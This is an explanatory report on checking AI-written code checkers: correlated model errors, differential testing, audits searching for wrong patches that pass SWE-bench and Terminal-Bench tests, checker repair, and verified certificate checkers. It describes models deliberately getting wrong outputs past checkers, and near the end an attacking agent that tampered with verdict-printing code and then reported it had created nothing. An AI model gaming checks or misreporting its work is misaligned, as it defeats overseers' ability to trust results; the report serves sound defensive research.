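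Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents, using the same specification and 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 opening tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs. Among all 48, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs from different agents often failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 87 of the 158 cross-agent pairs in which both programs had at least one failure.

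Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For the points (0,0), (4,0) and (2,1), the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5, but a circle of radius 2 can contain them. If the radius limit is 2.2, the points fit. Every program with this mistake reports that they don't, so an overseer who compared two such programs would see them agree.

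Extra versions still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. The other 32% failed on an average of about 416 inputs each, and none failed on more than 419. At least two of the Python programs failed on that same number of inputs, 419. Voting removed errors that only one program made, but almost none of the errors that programs shared.

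Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, examined a wider range of tasks, with 12 models and 224 contest problems. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is

E = F₁ · F₂ / T

For example, the formula predicts that two programs that fail 8 and 5 of 40 tests will share one failure on average. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than predicted, and on edge cases 71.8% did. The formula treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the excess comes from the differences in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. The cause matters little to an overseer, because the errors coincide either way.

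Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much a majority vote helps when the versions differ in various ways. The table shows the improvement from a vote of five programs, as a share of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed:

| What varies | All five the same | At least two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompting strategy | 42% | 44% |

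Rewording the request to the same model therefore adds little, while using another model adds more. Even so, the best pairing of models was correct on 97% of attempts, slightly below the best single model's 98%. Programs that fail in different ways can also share the same mistake. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. The models in this study are mostly small or older, so the exact percentages may not hold for newer systems.

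Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical software requires.

### Shared wrong answers in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions to compare hundreds of models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered incorrectly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, when random choices would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

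Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. By contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had failure patterns less like those of other models. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Kim and colleagues measured whether two models give the same answer when both are wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs fail on the same tests. An overseer can't assume from either result that checkers will become more independent as models improve.

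Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model usually overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A checker has the same weakness if its author works out the expected answers and makes the same errors as the model being checked.

How much two models' errors overlap varies widely from pair to pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports results for four pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, the share of cases in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47%. An overseer choosing a model to write a second checker can therefore test several candidates on questions with known answers and pick one whose errors overlap little with those of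 the first checker's author.

A majority vote is a poor way to settle disagreements between models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so someone who resolved every disagreement correctly could in principle have reached that figure. Differential testing requires the overseer to examine every disagreement because a vote discards correct minority answers.

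Xie and colleagues saw the same thing in a second experiment, on problems from another contest site, Codeforces. They took the expected outputs from three accepted human solutions and checked 1,795 of them by a vote among model-written programs. In 15 cases, another answer got more votes than the expected one. The answer with more votes was wrong in all 15. Brute force confirmed this for 13 cases, all from one problem. The inputs in the other two were too large for brute force, so the researchers decided those cases by argument.

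These experiments compared answers and programs, not checkers' verdicts. Two wrong programs can return different numbers, which alerts the overseer, but two checkers that are both wrong about a candidate always agree because only one wrong verdict is possible. An overseer can learn more from the comparison by having each checker report the expected result, or which requirement the candidate broke, along with its verdict.

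### Misreadings that every author shares

An ambiguous requirement can lead every author to misread it in the same way. Kamba and Sannai (2026), in *SPECA*, call this a semantic blind spot. They studied Ethereum, a blockchain network that runs on several independently written programs called clients. If every client contains the same misreading, comparing them won't reveal it.

Their system, SPECA, compares each client with the written specification instead. A language model extracts the requirements, which typically contain words such as "must" or "should", and turns them into a checklist. It then finds the code in each client that ought to meet each requirement. If a client fails an item, SPECA checks that item in every other client, because a requirement that misled one team may have misled others.

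Kamba and Sannai entered SPECA in a security contest covering 11 clients. The organisers accepted 17 of its 54 reports, and 13 of those 17 came from checking other clients for a problem already found in one. This suggests that a defect in one client is a good clue to defects in others. It doesn't show that every client had the same defect, a case that differential testing would miss.

The version of SPECA used in the contest found none of the medium- or high-severity problems. An improved version later found 3 of 11 known problems in a subset of the clients. Of the 37 rejected reports, 21 were based on wrong assumptions about the contest's scope or about which parts of the system an attacker could control.

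A checklist can also help an overseer, because it lets them compare a checker with the task description rather than with another author's reading of it. But a model that writes the checklist may misread the same ambiguous sentence as the checker's author. SPECA links every checklist item to its place in the specification, so a person can compare the two. When a sentence has two plausible readings, the overseer can ask whoever set the task which one they meant, or commission a checker for each reading and see which candidate outputs the checkers disagree on. Even checkers with machine-checked proofs are worth comparing, because each proof covers only the property that its author wrote down.

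### A lower bound on error

Disagreement also gives a minimum error rate, even if nobody knows the right answers. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, have a model write several programs for the same task and run them on the same inputs. They define two quantities:

- error, E: the probability that a randomly chosen program gives the wrong output on a random input
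- incoherence, I: the probability that two randomly chosen programs give different outputs on a random input

If two programs give different outputs, at least one is wrong. The probability of a disagreement therefore can't exceed the probability that the first program is wrong plus the probability that the second is wrong. Each of these is E, so

I ≤ 2E, and therefore E ≥ I / 2

If the programs disagree on 6% of inputs, for example, the model's error rate on that task is at least 3%. This bound holds no matter how strongly the errors are correlated, but only when each input has one correct output. If a task allows several, two correct programs can disagree.

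Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on the short Python problems in HumanEval and MBPP, with ten programs per problem and about 1,000 inputs. For the average model, disagreements between programs revealed errors on 66% of the HumanEval problems and 69% of the MBPP problems where at least one program was faulty. Where the programs never disagreed, the average error rate was 5% on HumanEval and 19% on MBPP, compared with 11% and 30% over all problems.

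Comparing more programs per problem revealed more of the faulty cases. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs revealed 40% of them, ten revealed 72%, and fifty revealed 81%. Increasing the randomness of the model's output also helped, because it made the programs more varied.

The same reasoning works for two checkers written by different models. Let e_A and e_B be the shares of all candidates on which each checker gives the wrong verdict, and let e_AB be the share on which both do. They disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so the share of disagreements is

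d = e_A + e_B − 2 · e_AB

The worse of the two checkers must therefore be wrong on at least d / 2 of the candidates. The order checker and the tally checker disagree on 14 of the 27 lists, so at least one of them must be wrong on 7 or more. The order checker is wrong on 9 and the tally checker on 5. The bound can be far too low because each error the checkers share, counted by e_AB, reduces the number of disagreements. The order checker and the version with `out == sorted(out)` never disagree, so the bound is zero, although both are wrong on 9 lists.

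## Searching for wrong outputs that pass, and repairing the checker

Comparing checkers reveals a gap only if some candidate in the pool falls into it. An overseer can also have a model, here called the searcher, try to produce a wrong output that the checker accepts. Unlike a fixed set of bad outputs, the searcher can adapt its next attempt by reading the checker or learning from each rejection.

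### How a search works

1. The searcher proposes a candidate, and the overseer runs the real checker on it.
2. If the checker rejects the candidate, the searcher can use that verdict to try again.
3. If the checker accepts it, the overseer runs the candidate and the reference solution on the same inputs. The searcher may have produced a correct solution by accident, and matching results on every input suggest that it did.
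4. If the results differ, the overseer decides whether the difference breaks a requirement of the task. If it does, the candidate is an executed counterexample.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) shows how much the feedback in the second step can add. Ray used fuzzing, the automatic generation of many unusual inputs, on small checkers of the kind that supply rewards in training. The checkers were for maths answers, the structured requests that models send to software tools, and short programs. Each of these three kinds had a strict version and a lenient version with deliberate flaws. The lenient versions accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong candidates, respectively, and the strict ones accepted none.

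In a further test with reworded candidates, 51% to 89% passed the lenient checker but failed the strict one, depending on the kind of task. Ray kept those candidates and made variations of them. After one round of this, the share that passed only the lenient checker was 100% for all three kinds of task.

As with mutants written to evade a test suite, that share isn't an error rate on ordinary outputs. A more useful result is the number of tasks or requirements for which the search found a wrong output that passes. Ray's figures also don't measure how common such flaws are, because Ray planted them.

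A search that finds nothing also needs checking. Ray ran 80 wrong tool requests through jsonschema, an existing open-source validator, which accepted none of them. But it couldn't parse any of them, so the run didn't show whether it would reject a parseable request with the wrong content.

### An audit of SWE-bench Verified

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) searched for wrong patches that pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, Rajan gave the searcher the task description, the tests that a fix has to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. The searcher then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem.

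With Claude Sonnet 4 as the searcher, 25 of 127 patches passed, on 14 tasks. Rajan first compared their changed lines with those of the reference patch and found five copies. Another model then wrote a script for each task that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which inputs the task description covers. Rajan ran each script twice on the reference patch, to exclude inputs with unstable results, and once on each candidate. Two more patches behaved like the reference on every input, and 18 differed on at least one.

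Those 18 patches came from 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). On three other tasks, every patch that passed was the correct fix. Without the comparison, Rajan would have reported 14 tasks (28.6%), including those three, as the first version of the paper did.

A stronger searcher, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found far more. The table gives the share of tasks that accepted a patch behaving differently from the reference, with averages of three runs for Sonnet 5.5:

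| Searcher | Different on any input | Different on an input the task describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference withheld | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last row is closer to the situation of an agent in training, which doesn't see the reference. It also shows why a passing patch isn't enough evidence that the checker is faulty. When Sonnet 5.5 worked without the reference, 28 of its 91 passing patches (31%) were the correct fix, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when it could see the reference it had to avoid. Rajan suggests that when a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the fix itself.

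The model may also have memorized the answer. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the task description for some of the benchmark's tasks.

Rajan also tried to confirm the audit using public scores, since models should pass tasks more often if the tests accept wrong patches. Across 134 models, the pass rate on the 14 originally flagged tasks was 14.1 percentage points higher than on other tasks of similar difficulty. However, randomly chosen sets of tasks produced a gap that large 8% of the time, and removing the three mistakenly flagged tasks cut the gap to 7.6 points. The gap was much larger for the tasks Sonnet 5.5 flagged, but mainly because it had flagged tasks that are easier to pass in general. Public scores therefore couldn't replace the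 direct comparison with the reference.

The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects, so these rates may not hold for the whole benchmark.

### When a different output is wrong

A patch that behaves differently from the reference can still be a valid fix. A person read the 20 Sonnet 4 patches that went through the second stage. Of the 18 that differed, the reader judged 11 clearly wrong and 7 borderline, so 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%) had a clearly wrong patch that passed. Nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5, so the 57.8% measures how often the tests accept different behaviour. They may accept wrong behaviour less often.

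Even a careful reader often can't tell whether a patch is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an earlier study that used a tool called PatchDiff to compare agents' patches with reference patches. That study's researchers examined 77 patches with suspicious differences in behavior. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51.

One safeguard is to list harmless differences before looking at any results. *Decided or Open?* (2026) excludes differences that come from the test environment, the wording of error messages, details the specification leaves open (such as the order of an unordered collection), or tests that simulate things like the time or the network. A patch that passes every remaining test stays "unknown", because passing doesn't prove it correct.

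Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, explain where harmless differences come from. Let T be the behaviour that the tests check, P the behaviour that the task requires and G everything that the reference solution does. If the task is well formed, then

T ⊆ P ⊆ G

The tests check only some of the requirements, and the reference meets them all but also includes choices that its author happened to make. A wrong candidate that passes breaks a requirement in P that lies outside T. A difference in the part of G outside P is harmless. Yao and colleagues therefore count a new test as proof that a candidate is wrong only if it meets three conditions:

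- It checks something that the task requires.
- The reference solution passes it.
- The candidate fails it.

In this system, one model writes the tests, and a second judges them against the task description without using the reference to infer what the task requires. The system refuted 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 runs that five coding benchmarks had accepted.

Rajan used a similar method on patches that a developer had used to train a coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. Of 873 patches, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the task describes. A model then judged 6.9% to be wrong. In 15 of the cases that it called harmless, the patch followed the task description more closely than the reference did. A second model agreed about most of the wrong patches but added others, so the estimate ranges from 6.4%, counting only patches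 that both models judged wrong, to 10.5%, counting those that either did. No person labelled these cases.

The rule for confirming errors may matter more than the search for them. Rajan reports that Yao and colleagues refuted 43.5% of accepted runs on DeepSWE, while Rajan confirmed 12 of 1,344 accepted patches (0.9%) as wrong. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) gave a different answer on a stated requirement. Two models both called 47 of these wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed 12 and was unsure about 15. The two studies covered different runs and models, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. Still, an overseer who saw only one of these figures would be misled about the benchmark. It is safer to report how many candidates differed, how many of those differed on a stated requirement, and how many a reviewer confirmed as wrong.

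### How results depend on the searcher

Rajan's two searchers were run against the same SWE-bench Verified tests, but the rate rose from 22.4% to 57.8%, so the audit result depends on both the checker and the searcher. Repeating the search can also reveal differing patches on more tasks. Sonnet 5.5 found them on 28, 29 and 28 tasks in its three runs, but on 35 tasks (71%) in at least one run.

The result also depends on what the searcher can see. Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 attack several newer benchmarks, once with only the information an agent would have and once with access to the tests. It got a wrong patch past the tests on 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.1 it succeeded on 2 of 62 tasks, and only after reading the checker. Rajan counted a success only if the candidate failed an additional check that the reference passed.

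A strong searcher can miss checker errors that a mechanical method finds. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades scientific results, Rajan gave an agent up to an hour per task to get a wrong result accepted. The agent failed on all 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then damaged the reference outputs of 40 tasks in fixed ways, such as scaling numbers or shuffling rows, without using a model. Five checkers accepted clearly wrong outputs, and the searches had missed all five gaps. An overseer should use both methods, because a searcher looks for shortcuts that an agent might take, while fixed changes reveal tolerances that are too wide and values that the checker never reads.

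### What counts as a repair

After a search finds a wrong output that passes, a change to the checker counts as a repair only if the new version still accepts the reference solution and rejects the wrong output. The overseer can test both conditions by running the code, without understanding how the repair works.

Consider the faulty sorting checker again, which accepts [1,1,1] for the input [3,1,2]. Suppose a model proposes five different tests to add:

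| Added test | [1,2,3], correct | [1,1,1], wrong | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output equals the input | rejects | rejects | No |
| Every number in the output occurs in the input | accepts | accepts | No |
| No number occurs twice | accepts | rejects | Yes, but it will reject [1,2,2] for the input [2,1,2] |
| The output and input have the same sum | accepts | rejects | Yes, but it still accepts [2,2,2] |
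| The output and input have the same tallies | accepts | rejects | Yes |

The rule removes the first two proposals. It can't distinguish between the last three, because it tests each repair on only one correct output and one wrong one. The overseer needs correct variants to catch a repair that is too strict, such as the third, and a new search to catch one that is too narrow, such as the fourth.

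Model-written repairs often fail even this simple rule. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the wrong patches from the audit, and ran each test on the reference patch first. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference. Rajan examined six tests that had failed this check in an earlier run and found a specific mistake in each, such as importing code from the wrong place or expecting the opposite of a function's documented behaviour.

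The gate enforces only the first half of the rule. For the second half, Rajan had a model judge whether each surviving test would reject the wrong patch, then ran the tests to check its judgments. With the gate in place, execution could settle 42 of the cases in which the judge had approved a test. The judge was wrong in 16 of them (38%), and each time the test accepted both the wrong patch and the reference. In a run without the gate, the judge rated 7 of 8 tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. An overseer who already has the wrong output can run the repaired checker on it, so there is no reason to ask a model whether the checker would reject it.

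Running the code helps only if it is the right code, and Rajan found two faults in the audit's own software that made it run the wrong code without an error message. The first fault loaded the wrong patches from a file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of 20 repair targets were not the ones Rajan had confirmed. The second applied only the parts of a patch that fitted and then ran the tests anyway. Rajan fixed the second fault by making the software stop with an error if a patch doesn't apply in full.

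The rule is achievable. In a later, larger round on the coding agent's training data, Rajan obtained a test that met both conditions for 290 of 324 patches that models had judged wrong. Such a test can also expose other wrong runs of the same task. On three of their five benchmarks, Yao and colleagues audited only a random sample of runs and tried each confirmed test on all the other runs of the same task. They found 72.4% of the wrong runs that a full audit had found, at 15.4% of the cost.

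*SWE-ABS* (2026) applies the same rule when it strengthens SWE-bench tests, and also instructs the model not to write tests that fit only the reference. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) uses a harder standard, running each model-written test suite on several correct and several incorrect patches for the same problem. Rajan reports that only 9.21% of the suites accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones.

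Testing a repaired checker on only the reference solution can miss that it now rejects other correct solutions. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) alternated between a model that searched for wrong outputs that passed and a model that repaired the checker. On one benchmark, they kept a repair only if a third model's honest solution then passed. On KernelBench, they ran the reference solution instead to save money. One repair there blocked a legitimate way of building kernels, and the test didn't detect this because the reference didn't use that method.

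### Tests that are already too strict

Making a checker stricter can cause it to reject more correct work, which is already a common problem. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks had flawed tests or descriptions. These were tasks that a model often failed, so the figure doesn't apply to all 500 tasks in the benchmark. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of tasks in a successor, SWE-bench Pro, were broken. In both benchmarks, the problem was often that the tests rejected correct work.

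The SWE-bench Pro audit also found tests that are too lenient. Human engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but OpenAI's agent-based review did so for 4.1%.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a large repair of the same benchmark. Over 404 hours, 23 engineers reviewed the flagged tasks, and in all the project repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. When an engineer rewrote a task description, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text. The project kept the rewrite only if that solution passed the tests. This produces a correct solution that is independent of the reference, which is a much better way to check whether the tests are too strict.

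The project did less about lenient tests. The engineers didn't write new tests, so the project removed 33 of the 34 tasks classed as having insufficient tests and added one check to the other. In the finished set, every reference patch passes and every empty patch fails. Rajan then searched 100 of the remaining 642 tasks and found wrong patches that passed on 23 of them. On another 35 tasks, Rajan couldn't determine whether a passing patch was correct. Models judged which patches were wrong, but each of the 23 tasks now has an additional test that accepts the reference patch and rejects the wrong one.

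### Repairing a checker against stronger models

An overseer may have to search for wrong outputs using a model weaker than the ones whose work the checker will later judge. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues tested whether a weaker model can make up for this by searching and repairing many times. They first moved each checker into a separate environment that the agent couldn't change. The weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then looked for wrong outputs that passed and repaired the checker, for up to 15 rounds.

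Three stronger models tested the results on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They had instructions to get a wrong output accepted, and in a separate test they tried to solve the tasks honestly. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded before and after the repairs:

| Testing model | Wrong passes, checker hidden | Wrong passes, checker readable | Honest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
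| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

The repairs worked well against models that couldn't see the checker, and the honest success rate barely changed. They worked much less well against models that could read it. Each model had three attempts per task, and Opus 5 got at least one wrong output past 72% of the repaired checkers it could read. GPT-5.6-Sol decided which accepted outputs were wrong, so these figures depend on a model's judgment.

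When the checker was hidden from Opus 5, the separate environment alone reduced wrong passes from 69.9% to 30.1%, and the repairs reduced them further to 12.1%. When Opus 5 could read the checker, the separate environment made little difference (99.3% to 96.1%), so nearly all of the improvement came from the repairs.

Testing the separated checkers with only a fixed list of known attacks would also have made them seem safer than they were. When Zeng and colleagues gave Opus 5 a list of publicly documented methods, it succeeded in 18.3% of attempts, compared with 30.1% when it had to find its own.

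It helped to search again after each repair. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated checker and repaired it once. They also tried that single repair with and without the tests that protect honest solutions. These are the results for Opus 5:

| Method | Wrong passes, checker readable | Honest success |
|---|---|---|
| One repair, with protection | 83.3% | 93.8% |
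| One repair, without protection | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Repeated search and repair, with protection | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The repeated version cost about $1.45 per task in model fees, compared with $0.24 for a single repair. When the checker was readable, wrong passes fell from 67.0% after ten rounds to 63.1% after the fifteenth and final round, so more rounds might have reduced them further.

The weaker model's search was more useful when it could read the checker's code. Zeng and colleagues found that Opus 5, when it could also read the checker, ended with a wrong-pass rate of 63.1% if the weaker model had searched with the code and 91.2% if it had searched without it. An overseer who has the checker's source should therefore give it to the searcher, even if the agents being checked will never see it.

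Each repair had to pass three tests before it took effect. A model reviewed the change to make sure it didn't remove important checks or alter the task. The repaired checker had to accept every stored honest solution. Finally, a model that had seen neither the reference nor the checker had to solve the task and pass. Without these tests, the repairs stopped slightly more wrong outputs, but Opus 5's honest success rate fell to 71.2%.

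Stored solutions aren't enough to test a repaired checker. In an image-classification task, the repaired checker accepted all 11 stored honest solutions but rejected a new one because the checker no longer received a file that the new solution needed. The weaker model corrected the repair, and the checker then accepted both the old and new solutions.

The results varied on other benchmarks. On SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, Gemini's honest success fell from 92.5% to 84.5%, so the repairs blocked some correct work. On KernelBench, where another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, made the repairs, none of Opus 5's attempts succeeded with the checker hidden, but 81.1% did when Opus 5 could read the checker. The second figure is the relevant one for an overseer who can't keep the checker's code secret.

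## Checkers with machine-checked proofs

Planted errors, mutants and searches test a checker on a sample of wrong outputs, so a wrong output outside the sample may still pass. A mathematical proof can rule out false acceptances across all outputs by showing that whenever the checker accepts an output y for an input x, y is correct for x.

Such a proof is hard to write if the checker has to work out the answer itself, because the proof must cover all the code that does so. The usual remedy is for the solver (the program or model that produces the answer) to supply a certificate, which is evidence that its answer is right. A small program then checks the certificate, and only that program needs a proof.

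### Certifying algorithms

A conventional program takes an input x and returns an output y. A certifying algorithm also returns a witness w, an easily checked proof that y is correct for x. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, give the greatest common divisor as an example. For 84 and 36 the answer is 12, and the witness is a pair of whole numbers, s = 1 and t = −2. The checker tests two things:

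- 12 divides both 84 and 36.
- 84s + 36t = 12.

The first test shows that 12 is a common divisor. The second shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 84 and 36 also divides 84s + 36t, which equals 12. If a solver returns 24, it can pass the second test with s = 2 and t = −4, but it fails the first because 24 doesn't divide 84. If it returns 6, it passes the first test but can't pass the second, because 84s + 36t is always a multiple of 12.

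Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan's *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1995) had earlier drawn attention to checking individual results. Its checkers mainly handle ordinary programs that supply no witness, and may rerun the program on other inputs to look for inconsistent answers.

Certificates suit a weak overseer because understanding why a certificate proves an answer can be much easier than understanding how to find one. The developers of LEDA, a library of graph algorithms, adopted certificates after a researcher sent them a graph in 1993 that LEDA had declared impossible to draw without crossing lines. The researcher included a drawing of it that had none. The developers took some days to find the bug. The later version returns a layout without crossings if one exists, and otherwise returns a part of the graph that can't be drawn without them. That program has 900 lines, and its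 checkers have 130.

McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but for many problems nobody has found one. They also warn that a program could alter its input before the checker reads it, so the checker should keep its own copy.

### A short checker with a missing test

LEDA's developers at first argued that their checkers were simple enough to be obviously correct, according to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019). Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, set out to prove correctness for three problems and found that one of the checkers was wrong.

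That checker was for the problem of forming as many pairs as possible when only some pairs are allowed and nobody can be in more than one. Suppose Ann can work with Ben or Cat, but Ben and Cat can't work together. Every allowed pair includes Ann, so there can be at most one pair, and this observation is the witness. LEDA's checker, a program that fits on one page, didn't test whether the pairs in the output were allowed. It would therefore accept "Ben and Cat", because that is one pair and one is the maximum. The faulty sorting checker had a similar omission.

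Alkassar and colleagues had to prove two things about each checker. One is that the code accepts exactly when a stated condition W holds. The other is that W is enough to guarantee a correct answer:

φ(x) ∧ W(x, y, w) ⇒ ψ(x, y)

Here φ(x) means that the input x is valid, and ψ(x, y) means that the output y is correct for x. A user of the checker has to read these definitions but not the proofs. The solver needs no proof because the checker rejects any wrong answer the solver produces.

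### Certifying that no solution exists

Some answers leave nothing to inspect. A SAT solver looks for true and false values that satisfy a list of clauses. If it finds some, anyone can substitute them and check, but if it reports that none exist, the user needs a certificate. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp gives an example with four clauses, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

1. x ∨ y
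2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

The certificate adds two clauses. Each comes with a hint, which lists the earlier clauses the checker needs, in order:

| Step | New clause | Hint | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | It assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true. |
| 6 | the empty clause | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 forces x to be true and clause 3 forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false. |

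The empty clause cannot be true, so deriving it proves that the four clauses contradict each other. The checker never searches, because the hints identify the clauses to check. If clause 4 were missing, setting both x and y to true would satisfy the rest. Step 6 would then fail because no remaining clause becomes false.

Even checkers for this simple format have had serious bugs. Philipp found that one widely used program, lrat-check, accepts an empty clause with no hints, and so wrongly confirms that a satisfiable formula has no solution. Another, drat-trim, reads a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8). It therefore takes −010 to mean −8 and finds a contradiction between the clauses 8 and −010, which concern different variables.

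### Agents that write and prove their own checkers

Philipp had AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, build verified checkers for three kinds of solver. The agents wrote every specification, proof and line of code. A human decided what to build and checked whether the specifications meant what they should, but read none of the code or proofs.

For nearly every certificate format, the agents wrote two checkers:

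1. They first wrote a specification in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. They proved that a checker accepts a certificate only if the claim is true, and Isabelle generated a working reference checker.
2. Separate agents then wrote a faster checker in the programming language Rust. They proved it correct with Verus, a verifier for Rust, against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle definitions.

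Once the specifications had been reviewed, the agents writing code against them were not allowed to change them. Otherwise, an agent that couldn't prove its code correct could weaken the specification until the proof succeeded.

This division of labour greatly reduces what a person has to read. The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust, while the specifications and their Rust copies come to about 5,100 lines. The Isabelle specification for the SAT format is 26 lines long.

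Verus turns a program into logical queries and accepts the program if z3, a solver from Microsoft, returns "unsatisfiable" for each one. A bug in z3 could therefore make Verus accept a faulty checker. To remove this dependence, Philipp modified z3 to produce certificates and ran the new checkers on them. The checkers accepted certificates for all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages, including the queries for the three checkers themselves. The argument isn't circular, because for each query at least one of the accepting checkers was built in Isabelle and doesn't rely on Verus.

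The two SAT certificate checkers also agreed on all 14,555 cases in a differential test. About 3,200 of these were certificates that a checker must reject, such as "proofs" that a satisfiable formula has no solution, and neither checker accepted any. The testing did find six differences in how the checkers read their input files. The agreement is weaker evidence than the number of cases suggests, because models from one family wrote both checkers and can make the same mistakes, and the agents working on the second checker had read the Isabelle definitions.

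Philipp also mutated the verified code itself, with the proof taking the place of a test suite. A mutant counted as killed if Verus could no longer verify it. Of 500 mutants, 492 compiled and verification killed 396 (80.5%). The 96 survivors show what the proofs leave open:

| What the surviving mutant changed | Number |
|---|---|
| It made a checker reject more certificates, which the theorem allows | 32 |
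| It changed a file reader whose output the checker examines anyway | 25 |
| It changed an example function with a missing or weak postcondition | 19 |
| Nothing, because it was equivalent | 10 |
| It changed how a checker reports its verdict | 5 |
| It changed starting values that the specification doesn't fix | 5 |

An agent sorted the survivors, mostly by reading the code. What the survivors have in common matters more here than the kill rate. An overseer may be able to tolerate a checker that rejects too much, but not one that reports the wrong verdict.

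### Errors outside the proofs

The five mutants of the verdict code led Philipp to write six more by hand, and Verus accepted all of them. One kind of mutant swapped the two ways of ending the program:

```
if certificate_ok:
    exit_rejected()
else:
    exit_verified()
```

The proof covered the calculation of `certificate_ok`, which was still correct, so the program passed verification even though it printed "verified" for every certificate it should have rejected. Philipp extended the proof to show that the program reaches the accepting exit only if it has established the claim. Verification then rejected all 23 mutants of this part of the code.

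The proof still did not cover the code that prints the verdict. In a later test, an attacking agent changed that code so that an environment variable could replace the printed line. The altered checker passed verification and the test suites, and it could print "VERIFIED" for a rejected proof, although its exit code still signalled rejection. The agent's final report claimed that it had created nothing. Philipp now has a tool that stops if any file containing such output code changes.

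A checker can also correctly certify the wrong problem if the parser, which turns the problem's text into the form the checker works on, misreads that text. For example, x ≥ 5 and x ≤ 5 are both true when x is 5. A parser that reads ≥ as > turns them into a contradiction, and even a perfect checker will certify that no solution exists. One of Philipp's parsers had neither a proof nor a second version to compare it with. An independent review found no such error in it, but the agents' own tests missed 15 of 18 mutants aimed at likely mistakes. Three of those 15 could have led to false certificates, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents needed 101 new tests to catch all 18.

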